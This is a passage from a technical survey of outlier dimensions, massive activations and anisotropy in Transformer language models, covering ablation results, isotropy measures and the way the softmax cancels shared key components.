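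In the six-dimensional example from the previous section, dimension 1 had values between 7 and 9. Setting it to 8 changes each token's value by at most 1, while setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Zeroing also changes the other dimensions through normalization. The hidden state of "birds" was (−0.3, 9, 0.6, −0.1, −2, 0.4), and its root mean square falls from 3.8 to 0.88 when the 9 becomes 0, so RMSNorm makes the five remaining entries 4.3 times larger. If performance collapses after zeroing, the model may therefore depend on the information in the dimension, or only on the dimension having a value near the usual one.

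Zero is an arbitrary value for a trained network, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) point out. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends replacing a value with the one the model computes for some other input, rather than with zero or the mean, partly because this preserves natural features such as outliers. However, in the convolutional image-recognition networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

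Sun, Chen and colleagues compared the two methods for massive activations, the huge values at a few tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of only 14.6, so zero is almost 88 standard deviations from the mean. They changed the massive activations once, in the layer where these first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Owen and colleagues later applied the same test to many more models. The first two rows below are from the original experiment, and the others are from the later one. All numbers are perplexities on Wikipedia text.

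| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, at most four values, to zero. The model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. When they instead replaced the massive activations with their mean values, accuracy was 68.94%. They concluded that massive activations work as fixed biases, which the model needs but which carry no information about the text.

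The later results support half of this conclusion. Replacing the outlier values with their mean was almost harmless in every model, so the values act as constants. But several models do not need the constant, and Owen and colleagues found no clear feature that distinguishes them from the models that collapse without it. Even two sizes of Gemma-3 differ in whether they need it.

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so these results may not hold for a dimension that is large at nearly all tokens. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) compared removing such a dimension with replacing it by its mean. They trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters, and in the standard Transformer one dimension had nearly the same large value for all tokens and across layers. Removing it from the input of the attention blocks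 raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70. Replacing it with its mean raised perplexity only to 16.89, about 8% above the original, so the dimension's variation matters a little but its constant value matters far more.

Removing the dimension from only the input to the queries and keys gave a perplexity of 280.51, while removing it from only the input to the values gave 16.86. The model therefore depends on the constant mainly for computing attention weights. A second Transformer, which normalized its queries and keys, was less fragile, but its perplexity was also higher when the dimension was removed from the query and key input (81.30) than from the value input (17.18).

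Nazari and colleagues also trained nine recurrent models, which replace softmax attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at each token. Removing the strongest dimension from these models raised perplexity by only 7% to 32%.

The BERT experiments set the gain and the bias to zero together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. The bias is a constant, and in some layers it is the main reason that dimension 308 or 381 is extreme. Some of the 27.9 points lost on MNLI may therefore come from removing a constant rather than information about the sentences.

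### Large values that predictions hardly use

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, chose their dimensions in another way. They looked for those that contribute most to the cosine similarity between hidden states, and asked whether the same dimensions also matter most for predictions. They set one dimension to zero in one of the last four layers and compared the model's predictions before and after:

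$$I(i,\ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(s)\,\|\,P_{i,\ell}(s)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P(s)$ is the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary for input $s$, and $P_{i,\ell}(s)$ is the distribution with dimension $i$ of layer $\ell$ set to zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Unlike the loss, it measures any change in the predictions, whether for better or worse.

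In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. In XLNet, the most extreme case, dimension 667 averages 180 in the last layer while the other dimensions average about −0.08, yet setting it to zero barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the dominant dimensions often had more influence than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest.

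A value can fall from 180 to 0 without changing the model's output if no later computation depends on it. This can happen most easily in the last layer, where only the output matrix still uses the hidden state. If a dimension adds about the same amount to every vocabulary word's score, the final softmax cancels it. Timkey and van Schijndel did not test whether this happens in XLNet.

Their result seems to contradict that of Kovaleva and colleagues, but both can be true because the experiments differ in two ways. First, Kovaleva and colleagues removed a dimension from all layers, so the error could grow from layer to layer, while the other group removed it from a single late layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues changed only the last layer of BERT, they also saw little effect. Second, the groups chose their dimensions by different criteria, and the XLNet dimensions in the 2021 removal test were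 those whose removal did the most damage. A dimension's share of cosine similarity is a poor guide to how much the model uses it, but some outlier dimensions are still essential.

### Frequent words

Puccetti and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and compared BERT's predictions with and without its outlier dimensions. Without them, BERT predicted frequent words more often and rare words less often, which gives some indication of what those dimensions do. RoBERTa behaved similarly.

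Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found the opposite in newer models. They studied only the last layer of eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 texts was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so they differ from dimensions such as 308, which are extreme through most of the model.

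The researchers gave each model 100 words of a Wikipedia text and had it predict the next token. They tested the intact model, the model with its outlier dimensions set to zero, and the model with all other dimensions set to zero.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without outliers | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens without outliers | Accuracy with only outliers |
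|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 7.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 0.0% |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 0.0% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first three models, removing the outliers made predictions more varied, because the models chose frequent words less often. With only the outliers left, OLMo-2 predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 texts. This crude strategy is still sometimes correct, since "the" and "a" together are the right answer 7.5% of the time.

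The last layer makes it possible to see how this works, because the score of each vocabulary token $v$ is a simple sum. With $O$ for the set of outlier dimensions, $h$ for the final hidden state and $U$ for the output matrix, it is

$$z_v = \sum_{j \in O} h_j U_{vj} + \sum_{j \notin O} h_j U_{vj}$$

In Pythia, the 36 outliers add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to a word that receives no addition. They do this even where the model correctly predicts "States", but there the other 5,084 dimensions raise the score of "States" enough for it to win. The outliers therefore favor common words by default, and the other dimensions outweigh this preference when the context calls for a different word. Zeroing the outliers is a fair test here because their constant contribution is what is being studied, and no later normalization spreads the change to other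 dimensions.

In Pythia's training checkpoints, the preference for common words appears before most of the outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, the model already overused words such as "the" and "of", but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing that dimension made no difference. By step 16,000 it had 22, and removing them lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 34.3%.

Five of the eight models fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers contribute almost nothing to the scores, and removing them lowers accuracy by less than half a point. StableLM-12B loses a great deal of accuracy, but its predictions become less varied instead of more.

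Without its outliers, BERT predicts frequent words more often, while most of the newer models predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the criteria for outliers may explain the discrepancy. Where the dimensions are removed probably matters at least as much. Zeroing a dimension just before the output removes only its contribution to the scores. Zeroing it in every layer of BERT damages the computation that relates each masked word to its context, and a model with little usable context does best by predicting common words. If so, BERT's shift toward frequent words results from general damage, and the two findings do not conflict. This explanation remains untested, since neither group compared the predicted words for both kinds of removal in the same model.

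### Reading a task from one dimension

Removing a dimension shows whether a model needs it, but not how much one could learn from that dimension alone. To test the latter, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks from GLUE. In each fine-tuned model, they kept only the dimension with the largest variance across sentences. They then classified each sentence by whether its value in that dimension was above or below a threshold.

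In GPT-2, the single dimension performed almost as well as the full model. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, it scored 91.69% and the full model scored 91.77%. The averages over all five tasks were 79.66% and 81.90%. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, also came fairly close to its full score (80.13% against 85.38%). The drop was larger for BERT, from 83.58% to 69.43%, and for RoBERTa, from 88.17% to 71.21%.

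These dimensions carry information about the text, which seems to conflict with the finding that outliers are mostly constant. Part of the difference comes from the definition. Rudman and colleagues call a dimension an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average, which excludes dimensions that are large but constant. Fine-tuning can also turn a mostly constant dimension into one that separates the answers to a task. In GPT-2, the same three dimensions were the strongest outliers before and after fine-tuning, but their variance grew and their mean shrank.

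Weaker outliers can also carry task information. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, using only BERT's strongest outlier lowered the full model's score by more than a fifth, while using only its fifth-strongest lowered it by 0.56%. Rudman and colleagues report that dimensions with more variance generally did better on their own. Their method may exaggerate this trend, because they tried thresholds in steps of 0.5 for every dimension. This step is very fine for GPT-2's strongest outlier, whose standard deviation is about 59, but coarse for BERT's, where it is about 2.2, and coarser still for ordinary dimensions.

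## Do outlier dimensions cause anisotropy?

Outlier dimensions cause most of the anisotropy in the small language models of 2018 and 2019. One to three dimensions account for most of the similarity between the hidden states of unrelated words in BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. But anisotropy can also arise without outlier dimensions, because a mean shared by all hidden states makes them similar even when it is spread in small amounts across hundreds of dimensions. Some larger models also seem to have outlier dimensions without much anisotropy. The answer also depends on the measure, because two common measures of anisotropy can give opposite results for the same vectors.

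### Splitting the cosine by dimension

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. The average is zero for isotropic vectors, which point in all directions equally. With 768 dimensions, the cosine of a single pair is also usually close to zero, and only about one pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.06. Ethayarajh found no isotropic layer in BERT, GPT-2 or ELMo, a 2018 model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. In GPT-2's last layer, the hidden states of almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction.

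A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel could split the average into contributions. For the hidden states $x$ and $y$ of two random tokens, the contribution $C_j$ of dimension $j$ and the anisotropy $A$ are

$$C_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_j\,y_j}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right], \qquad A = \sum_j C_j$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs. If all the contributions are about equal, anisotropy is a property of the whole space. If one exceeds all the others combined, that dimension accounts for most of it.

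A large mean is enough to make a contribution large. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of dimension $j$. The dot product of two independent tokens is on average $\sum_j \mu_j^2$, and the squared length of a hidden state is on average $\sum_j (\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2)$. As long as the lengths do not vary much, this gives

$$A \approx \frac{\sum_j \mu_j^2}{\sum_j (\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2)}$$

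Suppose 767 dimensions have mean 0 and variance 1, and one more dimension always has the value 30. The expected cosine between two vectors is then about $900/(900+767)$, or 0.54. Without the extra dimension it would be 0. One dimension brings the average cosine to one half when its value is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the standard deviation of an ordinary dimension. That is about 28 times in a model with 768 dimensions and 64 times in one with 4,096, so wider models need more extreme outliers for the same effect.

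XLNet's dimension 667 has a mean of 180 in the last layer, far above this threshold. The other dimensions have means near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77, so together they add only about 460 to the squared length, compared with 32,400 from dimension 667. The formula predicts an average cosine of 0.99, but the measured value is 0.88. The prediction is too high because the formula treats dimension 667 as nearly constant, while Timkey and van Schijndel report that its variance is exceptionally high. Values near zero in about 5% of tokens would be enough to explain the difference, because a pair's cosine isn't high if either token has such a value.

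### How much a few dimensions contribute

Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through four models, in sequences of 128 tokens, and compared 500,000 random pairs per layer. All four models have 768 dimensions and 12 layers. Layer 0 in the table is the input to the first layer, and the last three columns give the shares of the dimensions that contribute most in that layer.

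| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.48 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.89 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

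In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributes at least 99% of the average cosine. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three dimensions together contribute 81%. In the older models Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, the average cosine is 0.10 to 0.13, and no dimension contributes much more than a tenth of it.

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artifact of a few dimensions and not a global property of the space. They report that removing five dimensions lowers the average cosine similarity to 0.25 or less in every layer. That cannot be true of GPT-2's layer 0, where the average is 0.48 and the five dimensions that contribute most account for at most 26% of it. The vectors that enter GPT-2's first layer are therefore quite anisotropic, even though no dimension dominates. From the first layer on, their conclusion fits these four models well.

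The researchers removed dimensions from recorded vectors, so the models ran as usual. The result shows which coordinates produce a high average cosine, but not what would happen to the other coordinates if a model had never developed outliers.

In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the hidden states of first tokens from different texts have an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99. Among all other tokens, the average is 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. First tokens make up less than 1% of the sample, so they barely affect the overall average. Anisotropy in these models comes mainly from dimensions that are large for most tokens, rather than from huge values at the first token.

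### Which pairs look similar

A constant outlier raises all cosines but mostly preserves the ranking of pairs by similarity. In the example with the value 30, a pair that was more similar than average without the extra dimension would usually remain so with it. An outlier that varies from token to token can also change the ranking.

To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel calculated the cosine of each pair with and without the largest contributor, then computed the squared correlation $r^2$ between the two lists. A value of 1 would mean that the remaining dimensions explain all the differences between pairs. $r^2$ was 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT and 0.028 in layer 12 of XLNet. In GPT-2's last layer, it was 0.82 after removing one dimension and 0.23 after removing three. So in the later layers, a few dimensions largely determine which words look similar. For the two older kinds of word vectors,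 $r^2$ stayed above 0.92 even without their five largest contributors.

Luo and colleagues seem to disagree, since they say that outlier values in BERT and RoBERTa vary little between vectors. But a little variation is enough, because the cosine multiplies it by the large mean. If the outlier in the example above has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1.6, about 5% of the mean, it contributes as much to the differences between cosines as the other 767 dimensions together.

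BERT's last layer seems to be a case of this kind. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, which subtracts one vector from the other, so a shared mean cancels out. Removing the dimension with the largest variance left $r^2$ at 0.99, so no single dimension varies enough to dominate the distances. But removing the largest contributor to the cosine lowered $r^2$ for the cosines to 0.21.

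### Standardizing and clipping

If a few coordinates distort the cosine, rescaling them should repair it. Standardization subtracts each dimension's mean over a large text sample and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Standardization gives every dimension mean 0 and variance 1, so none can dominate the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines of word pairs with human similarity ratings from four datasets. They used 1,894 words and averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardization brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer of the four models, except the early layers of BERT.

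Earlier researchers found that the last layers agree poorly with human ratings and concluded that these layers no longer represent word meaning well. After standardization, the later layers agreed with the ratings at least as well as the middle ones. They still contained the information about meaning, but the outliers had kept cosine similarity from reflecting it.

Subtracting only the mean also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. In those layers it also brings the average cosine close to zero, but the outlier dimensions keep their large variance and still determine which pairs look similar. A low average cosine therefore does not guarantee that the cosine reflects the whole vector.

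Luo and colleagues used a cruder repair they call clipping, which sets the outlier dimensions to zero in the recorded vectors. BERT and RoBERTa became nearly isotropic. Before clipping, RoBERTa's average cosine similarity was above 0.5 in every layer after the first. Some anisotropy remained, and Luo and colleagues regard outliers as only part of the explanation.

They then tested whether the clipped vectors were more useful. One task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, using only the cosine similarity between its two vectors. Clipping raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa, where guessing gives 50%. These gains are small, and each score is the best across all layers and nine thresholds, selected and measured on the same 5,428 sentence pairs.

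Clipping helped more with whole sentences. On STS-B, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.586 to 0.631 for BERT and from 0.566 to 0.606 for RoBERTa. Averaged GloVe vectors still beat both clipped models on four of seven sentence datasets, so the outliers were not the only problem. Clipping made almost no difference to classifiers trained on the vectors. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4% and RoBERTa's rose from 88.4% to 88.7%. A trained classifier can give an unhelpful dimension a small weight, but cosine similarity weights all dimensions equally.

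### A drift across many dimensions

The approximate formula for $A$ depends on the sum of the squared means, regardless of how many dimensions contribute to it. In the example, one dimension with a mean of 30 contributed 900. If all 768 dimensions had a mean of 1.08 and a variance of 1 instead, the sum would again be about 900 and the average cosine again 0.54, but removing any single dimension would barely change that average.

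Drift is a mean vector shared by all hidden states. An outlier dimension with a large mean is the special case in which the drift lies almost entirely along one coordinate axis. Rotating all hidden states can turn drift spread across many dimensions into this special case without changing any cosine similarity. The average cosine similarity is therefore the same in both cases, and only its breakdown by dimension distinguishes them.

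Research on drift developed separately from research on outliers. In 2019, Gao and colleagues attributed drift in text-generating models to rare and unused tokens. *Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) argued that the whole cloud of hidden states has drifted away from the origin, rather than lying in a narrow cone as commonly described. A distant cloud looks narrow from the origin even if its points are spread evenly around their own center. According to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the mean made the vectors almost perfectly isotropic.

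This result does not show whether the drift was spread over many dimensions, because subtracting the mean removes a single large outlier just as well. GPT-2 appears to have both kinds of drift. Many dimensions contribute to the average cosine in the vectors entering its first layer. In its last layer, three dimensions contribute 97% of it.

### Characters, speech and images

If rare tokens were the only cause of drift, models without a vocabulary of words should have much less of it. Godey and colleagues tested five models that build their input from characters or bytes, and all five had clearly anisotropic hidden states in at least one layer. Three of the models also predict characters or bytes, so rare words play no direct role in their output either. These three seemed even more anisotropic than the other two.

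The result extended to speech models, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. Image models varied more. Of the four Transformers that Godey and colleagues ran on ImageNet photographs, MiT was isotropic and ViT had a low average cosine in all layers. All the image models based on convolution, which combines neighboring pixels instead of using attention over the whole image, were also isotropic except ResNet-50. Some of these networks use batch normalization, which removes drift by subtracting the mean over many inputs, but ConvNeXt was isotropic without it.

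Godey and colleagues conclude that anisotropy comes from self-attention itself, partly because of further experiments with queries and keys. The survey alone supports the weaker claim that anisotropy is common in Transformers whatever data they process. Attention does not always lead to anisotropy, as in MiT and ViT, and anisotropy can arise without attention, as in ELMo and ResNet-50. Godey and colleagues say that they correlate factors and do not prove causes.

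They also tested whether drift explains the anisotropy by checking, for each model, whether layers with a longer mean vector had a higher average cosine. The correlation was significant for most text models, but not for GPT-2, HuBERT or one version of Whisper. This does not rule out drift as an explanation in those models, because the average cosine in the formula for $A$ depends on the length of the mean relative to the size of the hidden states. If both grow in proportion from layer to layer, the mean gets longer while the cosine stays the same. The test also used only about a dozen layers per model.

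The survey does not measure how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine, so it does not show whether outliers cause the anisotropy in these models. Two earlier findings suggest that a model can have one without the other. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in a speech model, although every speech model in the survey was anisotropic. They also found two candidate outliers in a Vision Transformer, the type of model for which Godey and colleagues measured a low average cosine. Neither comparison is exact, because the two groups may have used different versions of the models, and Puccetti and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier only if removing it damaged the model enough.

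### Large models without anisotropy

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reach the opposite conclusion to Godey and colleagues. They found that the larger models in the Pythia family are isotropic. They attribute this to the last LayerNorm, whose parameters develop during training in a way that makes its output isotropic. They also found that anisotropic models do not develop during training as earlier theories predicted.

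Macocco and colleagues, however, counted 36 outlier dimensions in the last layer of Pythia-12B, the largest model of the family. The two findings are compatible because a model can have outliers that are too weak to raise the average cosine much. If the 36 outliers among Pythia-12B's 5,120 dimensions each had a mean of three ordinary standard deviations, their squared means would add up to 324, and the average cosine would be about $324/(324+5120)$, or 0.06. This example is only illustrative, but it shows that outlier dimensions can influence which words a model predicts without making its hidden states anisotropic.

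*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that neither BERT nor Llama produces isotropic word vectors. BERT had looked less anisotropic than GPT-2 in earlier work, so the researchers expected Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a reduced version of a Llama model, to become less anisotropic if they let each token also attend to later ones. Instead, the average similarity between its vectors rose in every layer.

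### What the average cosine misses

*IsoScore*, by Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, argues that the average cosine is not an appropriate measure of isotropy. It detects a shared mean but can miss vectors that vary mostly along one line. For example, if half the hidden states pointed one way and half the opposite way, the average cosine would be about zero, even though the vectors would all lie along one line.

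Their alternative looks at the variance instead. As Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, describe it, IsoScore first rotates the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then collects the variances of the coordinates in a vector $V$, rescales $V$ to length $\sqrt{d}$, and measures how far the result is from a vector of ones:

$$\text{defect} = \left\| \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|V\|}\,V - \mathbf{1} \right\|$$

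IsoScore's isotropy defect is zero if the variance is the same in all directions. Variance does not depend on the mean, so IsoScore cannot detect any drift.

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) uses a third measure, which is the share of the total variance that lies along the single strongest direction after the mean is subtracted. Three artificial sets of 768-dimensional vectors, in which the ordinary dimensions have variance 1, show how these measures differ. For IsoScore, the table gives the cosine between $V$ and the vector of ones, which is 1 when the variance is perfectly even and falls as the defect grows.

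| Vectors | Average cosine | The same after removing the most extreme dimension | Evenness of variance | Share of variance in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension fixed at 30 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| Mean of 1.08 in every dimension | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.1% |
| One dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 54% |

The first set is strongly anisotropic by the average cosine and almost perfectly isotropic by the other two measures. The third set shows the opposite pattern. So whether an outlier dimension causes anisotropy depends partly on whether its mean or its variance is large, and on which of the two the measure detects.

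With their measure, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that anisotropy in models such as GPT-2, OPT, Llama-2 and Falcon is highest in the middle layers and lower toward the first and last layers. In BERT and related models, it was more even across layers. Massive activations could contribute to the peak in the middle layers. In LLaMA2-7B, a single value of 2,622, the largest reported, would add about 1,700 to the variance of its dimension over 4,096 tokens, while the ordinary values together would add roughly 400 across the 4,096 dimensions. That one token would put about 80% of the variance into one direction. It would barely change the average cosine similarity, because it appears in very few of the token pairs being averaged.

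The choice of measure and layer may also explain why findings about Pythia seem to conflict. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured variance in all layers and saw anisotropy in Pythia-2.8B grow during training and then level off. Machina and Mercer found isotropy, which they trace to the last LayerNorm.

Hidden states can also have a low isotropy score over the whole space but be spread more evenly within parts of it. Cai and colleagues (2021) reported that hidden states form separate clusters and that the vectors within each cluster are isotropic. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, took this as a sign that Transformers already make good use of their dimensions, so forcing them to be isotropic might not help.

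### Does anisotropy do harm?

To find out, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned models with three methods that others had proposed for increasing isotropy. One penalizes high cosine similarity between the vectors in the output matrix, another evens out the strengths of that matrix's main directions, and the third learns a mapping from the hidden states to an isotropic space.

Ding and colleagues tested methods for making representations more isotropic on BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT, running each GLUE task three times. The methods significantly improved on the unmodified models in two of 100 comparisons, no more than expected by chance. In translation, evening out the output matrix made it almost perfectly isotropic, but the quality score fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. Ding and colleagues advise against using these methods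 to improve performance.

The experiment provides less evidence about outlier dimensions because none of the three methods directly removes outliers from the intermediate layers. The first two change the output matrix, and the third changes the final hidden states. The lower translation score also doesn't show that anisotropy itself is useful, because the method makes a major change to a matrix that the model had already learned to use.

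Mickus and Attieh suggest why isotropy might hurt some tasks. A linear classifier works best if all examples with the same label lie close together and far from examples with other labels. Perfectly even variance requires the points to spread out in all directions, including points with the same label. The two goals are compatible only if no two examples share a label.

Mickus and Attieh checked this on four tasks by adjusting word and sentence vectors directly to suit a linear classifier. As the clusters became clearer, IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Their argument covers linear classifiers, and they say they have not extended it to networks with nonlinear layers.

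Their account reconciles many conflicting results. Tasks that depend on small differences in similarity, such as ranking word pairs or searching documents, tend to benefit from isotropy, while classification does not. The clipping experiment by Luo and colleagues fits this pattern, since removing outliers improved results on sentence similarity but had almost no effect on trained classifiers.

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2024), Rudman and Eickhoff added a term to the training objective that can raise or lower IsoScore. Making the hidden states less isotropic improved performance on most of the tasks and models they tried. The newer Llama experiments in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* also give little reason to treat anisotropy as a defect. The models trained to bring labeled pairs of similar texts closer together generally did best on tests of word meaning, and one of them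 was the most anisotropic of all the models.

A correlation between geometry and performance can also come from the training settings. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. Weaker weight decay lowered the effective rank substantially, but its effect on performance was inconsistent. Larger batches raised the rank without reliably improving the model. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, weak weight decay also made models lose more accuracy in 8-bit arithmetic. A comparison between models with and without outliers can therefore be misleading if their training settings also differ.

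## How can a large dimension or a shared drift make attention sharp?

Attention is sharp when one key's logit is well above the others in the same row. A large value that all keys share cannot create this gap, because the softmax cancels it. A large value that all queries share can help only if the keys differ along the direction the queries point in. Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which complicates this rule by giving identical keys different logits at different distances from the query.

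### How large the gap has to be

Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to one of 512 tokens and divides the rest equally among the other 511. If the favored logit exceeds the others by $g$, then

$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + 511} = 0.9, \qquad g = \ln(9 \times 511) \approx 8.4$$

The entropy of this row is about 1.4 bits, compared with a maximum of 9. A weight of 50% would need a gap of 6.2. The required gap grows slowly with the length of the text. Putting 90% of the weight on one token among 131,072 needs a gap of 14.0.

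Chance differences between tokens are too small to make attention sharp. Under the assumptions behind the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$, logits have a variance of about 1. The largest of 512 such logits is typically about 3 above the average, which gives its token only about 2% of the weight. In a head with 64-entry keys, the scaling divides dot products by 8, so a logit gap of 8.4 requires dot products that differ by about 67.

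Logits can grow without the gaps between them growing, because the softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that multiplying all the logits by a positive factor changes how concentrated the weights are. Lengthening queries and keys without changing their directions therefore sharpens attention, while enlarging only the part shared by all keys does not, because it adds the same amount to every logit in a row.

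### What the softmax cancels

Let $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ be the mean query and mean key over the tokens of a text, and let $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_j$ be the deviations of single tokens from these means. Then $q_i = \bar q + \tilde q_i$ and $k_j = \bar k + \tilde k_j$, and their dot product has four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q \cdot \bar k \;+\; \tilde q_i \cdot \bar k \;+\; \bar q \cdot \tilde k_j \;+\; \tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_j$$

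The two terms that contain the mean key add up to $q_i \cdot \bar k$, which has the same value for every key in row $i$. In the softmax, the factor $e^{q_i \cdot \bar k/\sqrt{d_k}}$ therefore appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and drops out:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{(\bar q \cdot \tilde k_j + \tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_j)/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_l e^{(\bar q \cdot \tilde k_l + \tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_l)/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

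*Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2020) derived this split for attention between image pixels. The paper's name for $\bar q \cdot \tilde k_j$ is the unary term, because it depends on only one token, and $\tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_j$ is the pairwise term. The unary term favors the same keys for every query. If it dominates, most tokens attend to the same few tokens, and the attention map shows vertical stripes.

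The cancellation is exact for any fixed vector that all keys share, not only for their mean. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved that a learned bias in the keys is therefore redundant, whereas a bias in the queries is not. A query bias is a drift that the model can learn directly. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) contains the same result and adds that the query bias produces attention based only on the content of the keys.

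*SageAttention2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) relies on the cancellation. It speeds up attention by computing the dot products with 4-bit integers from −7 to 7. On this scale, any entry more than 14 times smaller than the largest rounds to zero. Queries and keys have strong outliers but differ little from token to token, so the method subtracts their means before rounding. It never computes the two terms with the mean key, but it adds back the unary term because omitting it would change the weights.

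The unary term can also be useful. Yin and colleagues trained image networks, each with only one of the two terms, to label every pixel of a street scene. They measured how much of the attention fell within 5 pixels of an object's outline. With the unary term alone, the overlap was 0.460, compared with 0.135 for random attention. With the pairwise term alone, attention mostly stayed among pixels of the same category (0.635, compared with 0.259 for random attention). So in this task, the pixels that the unary term favored for every query tended to be near outlines, which are informative for the whole image.

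### An example with three keys

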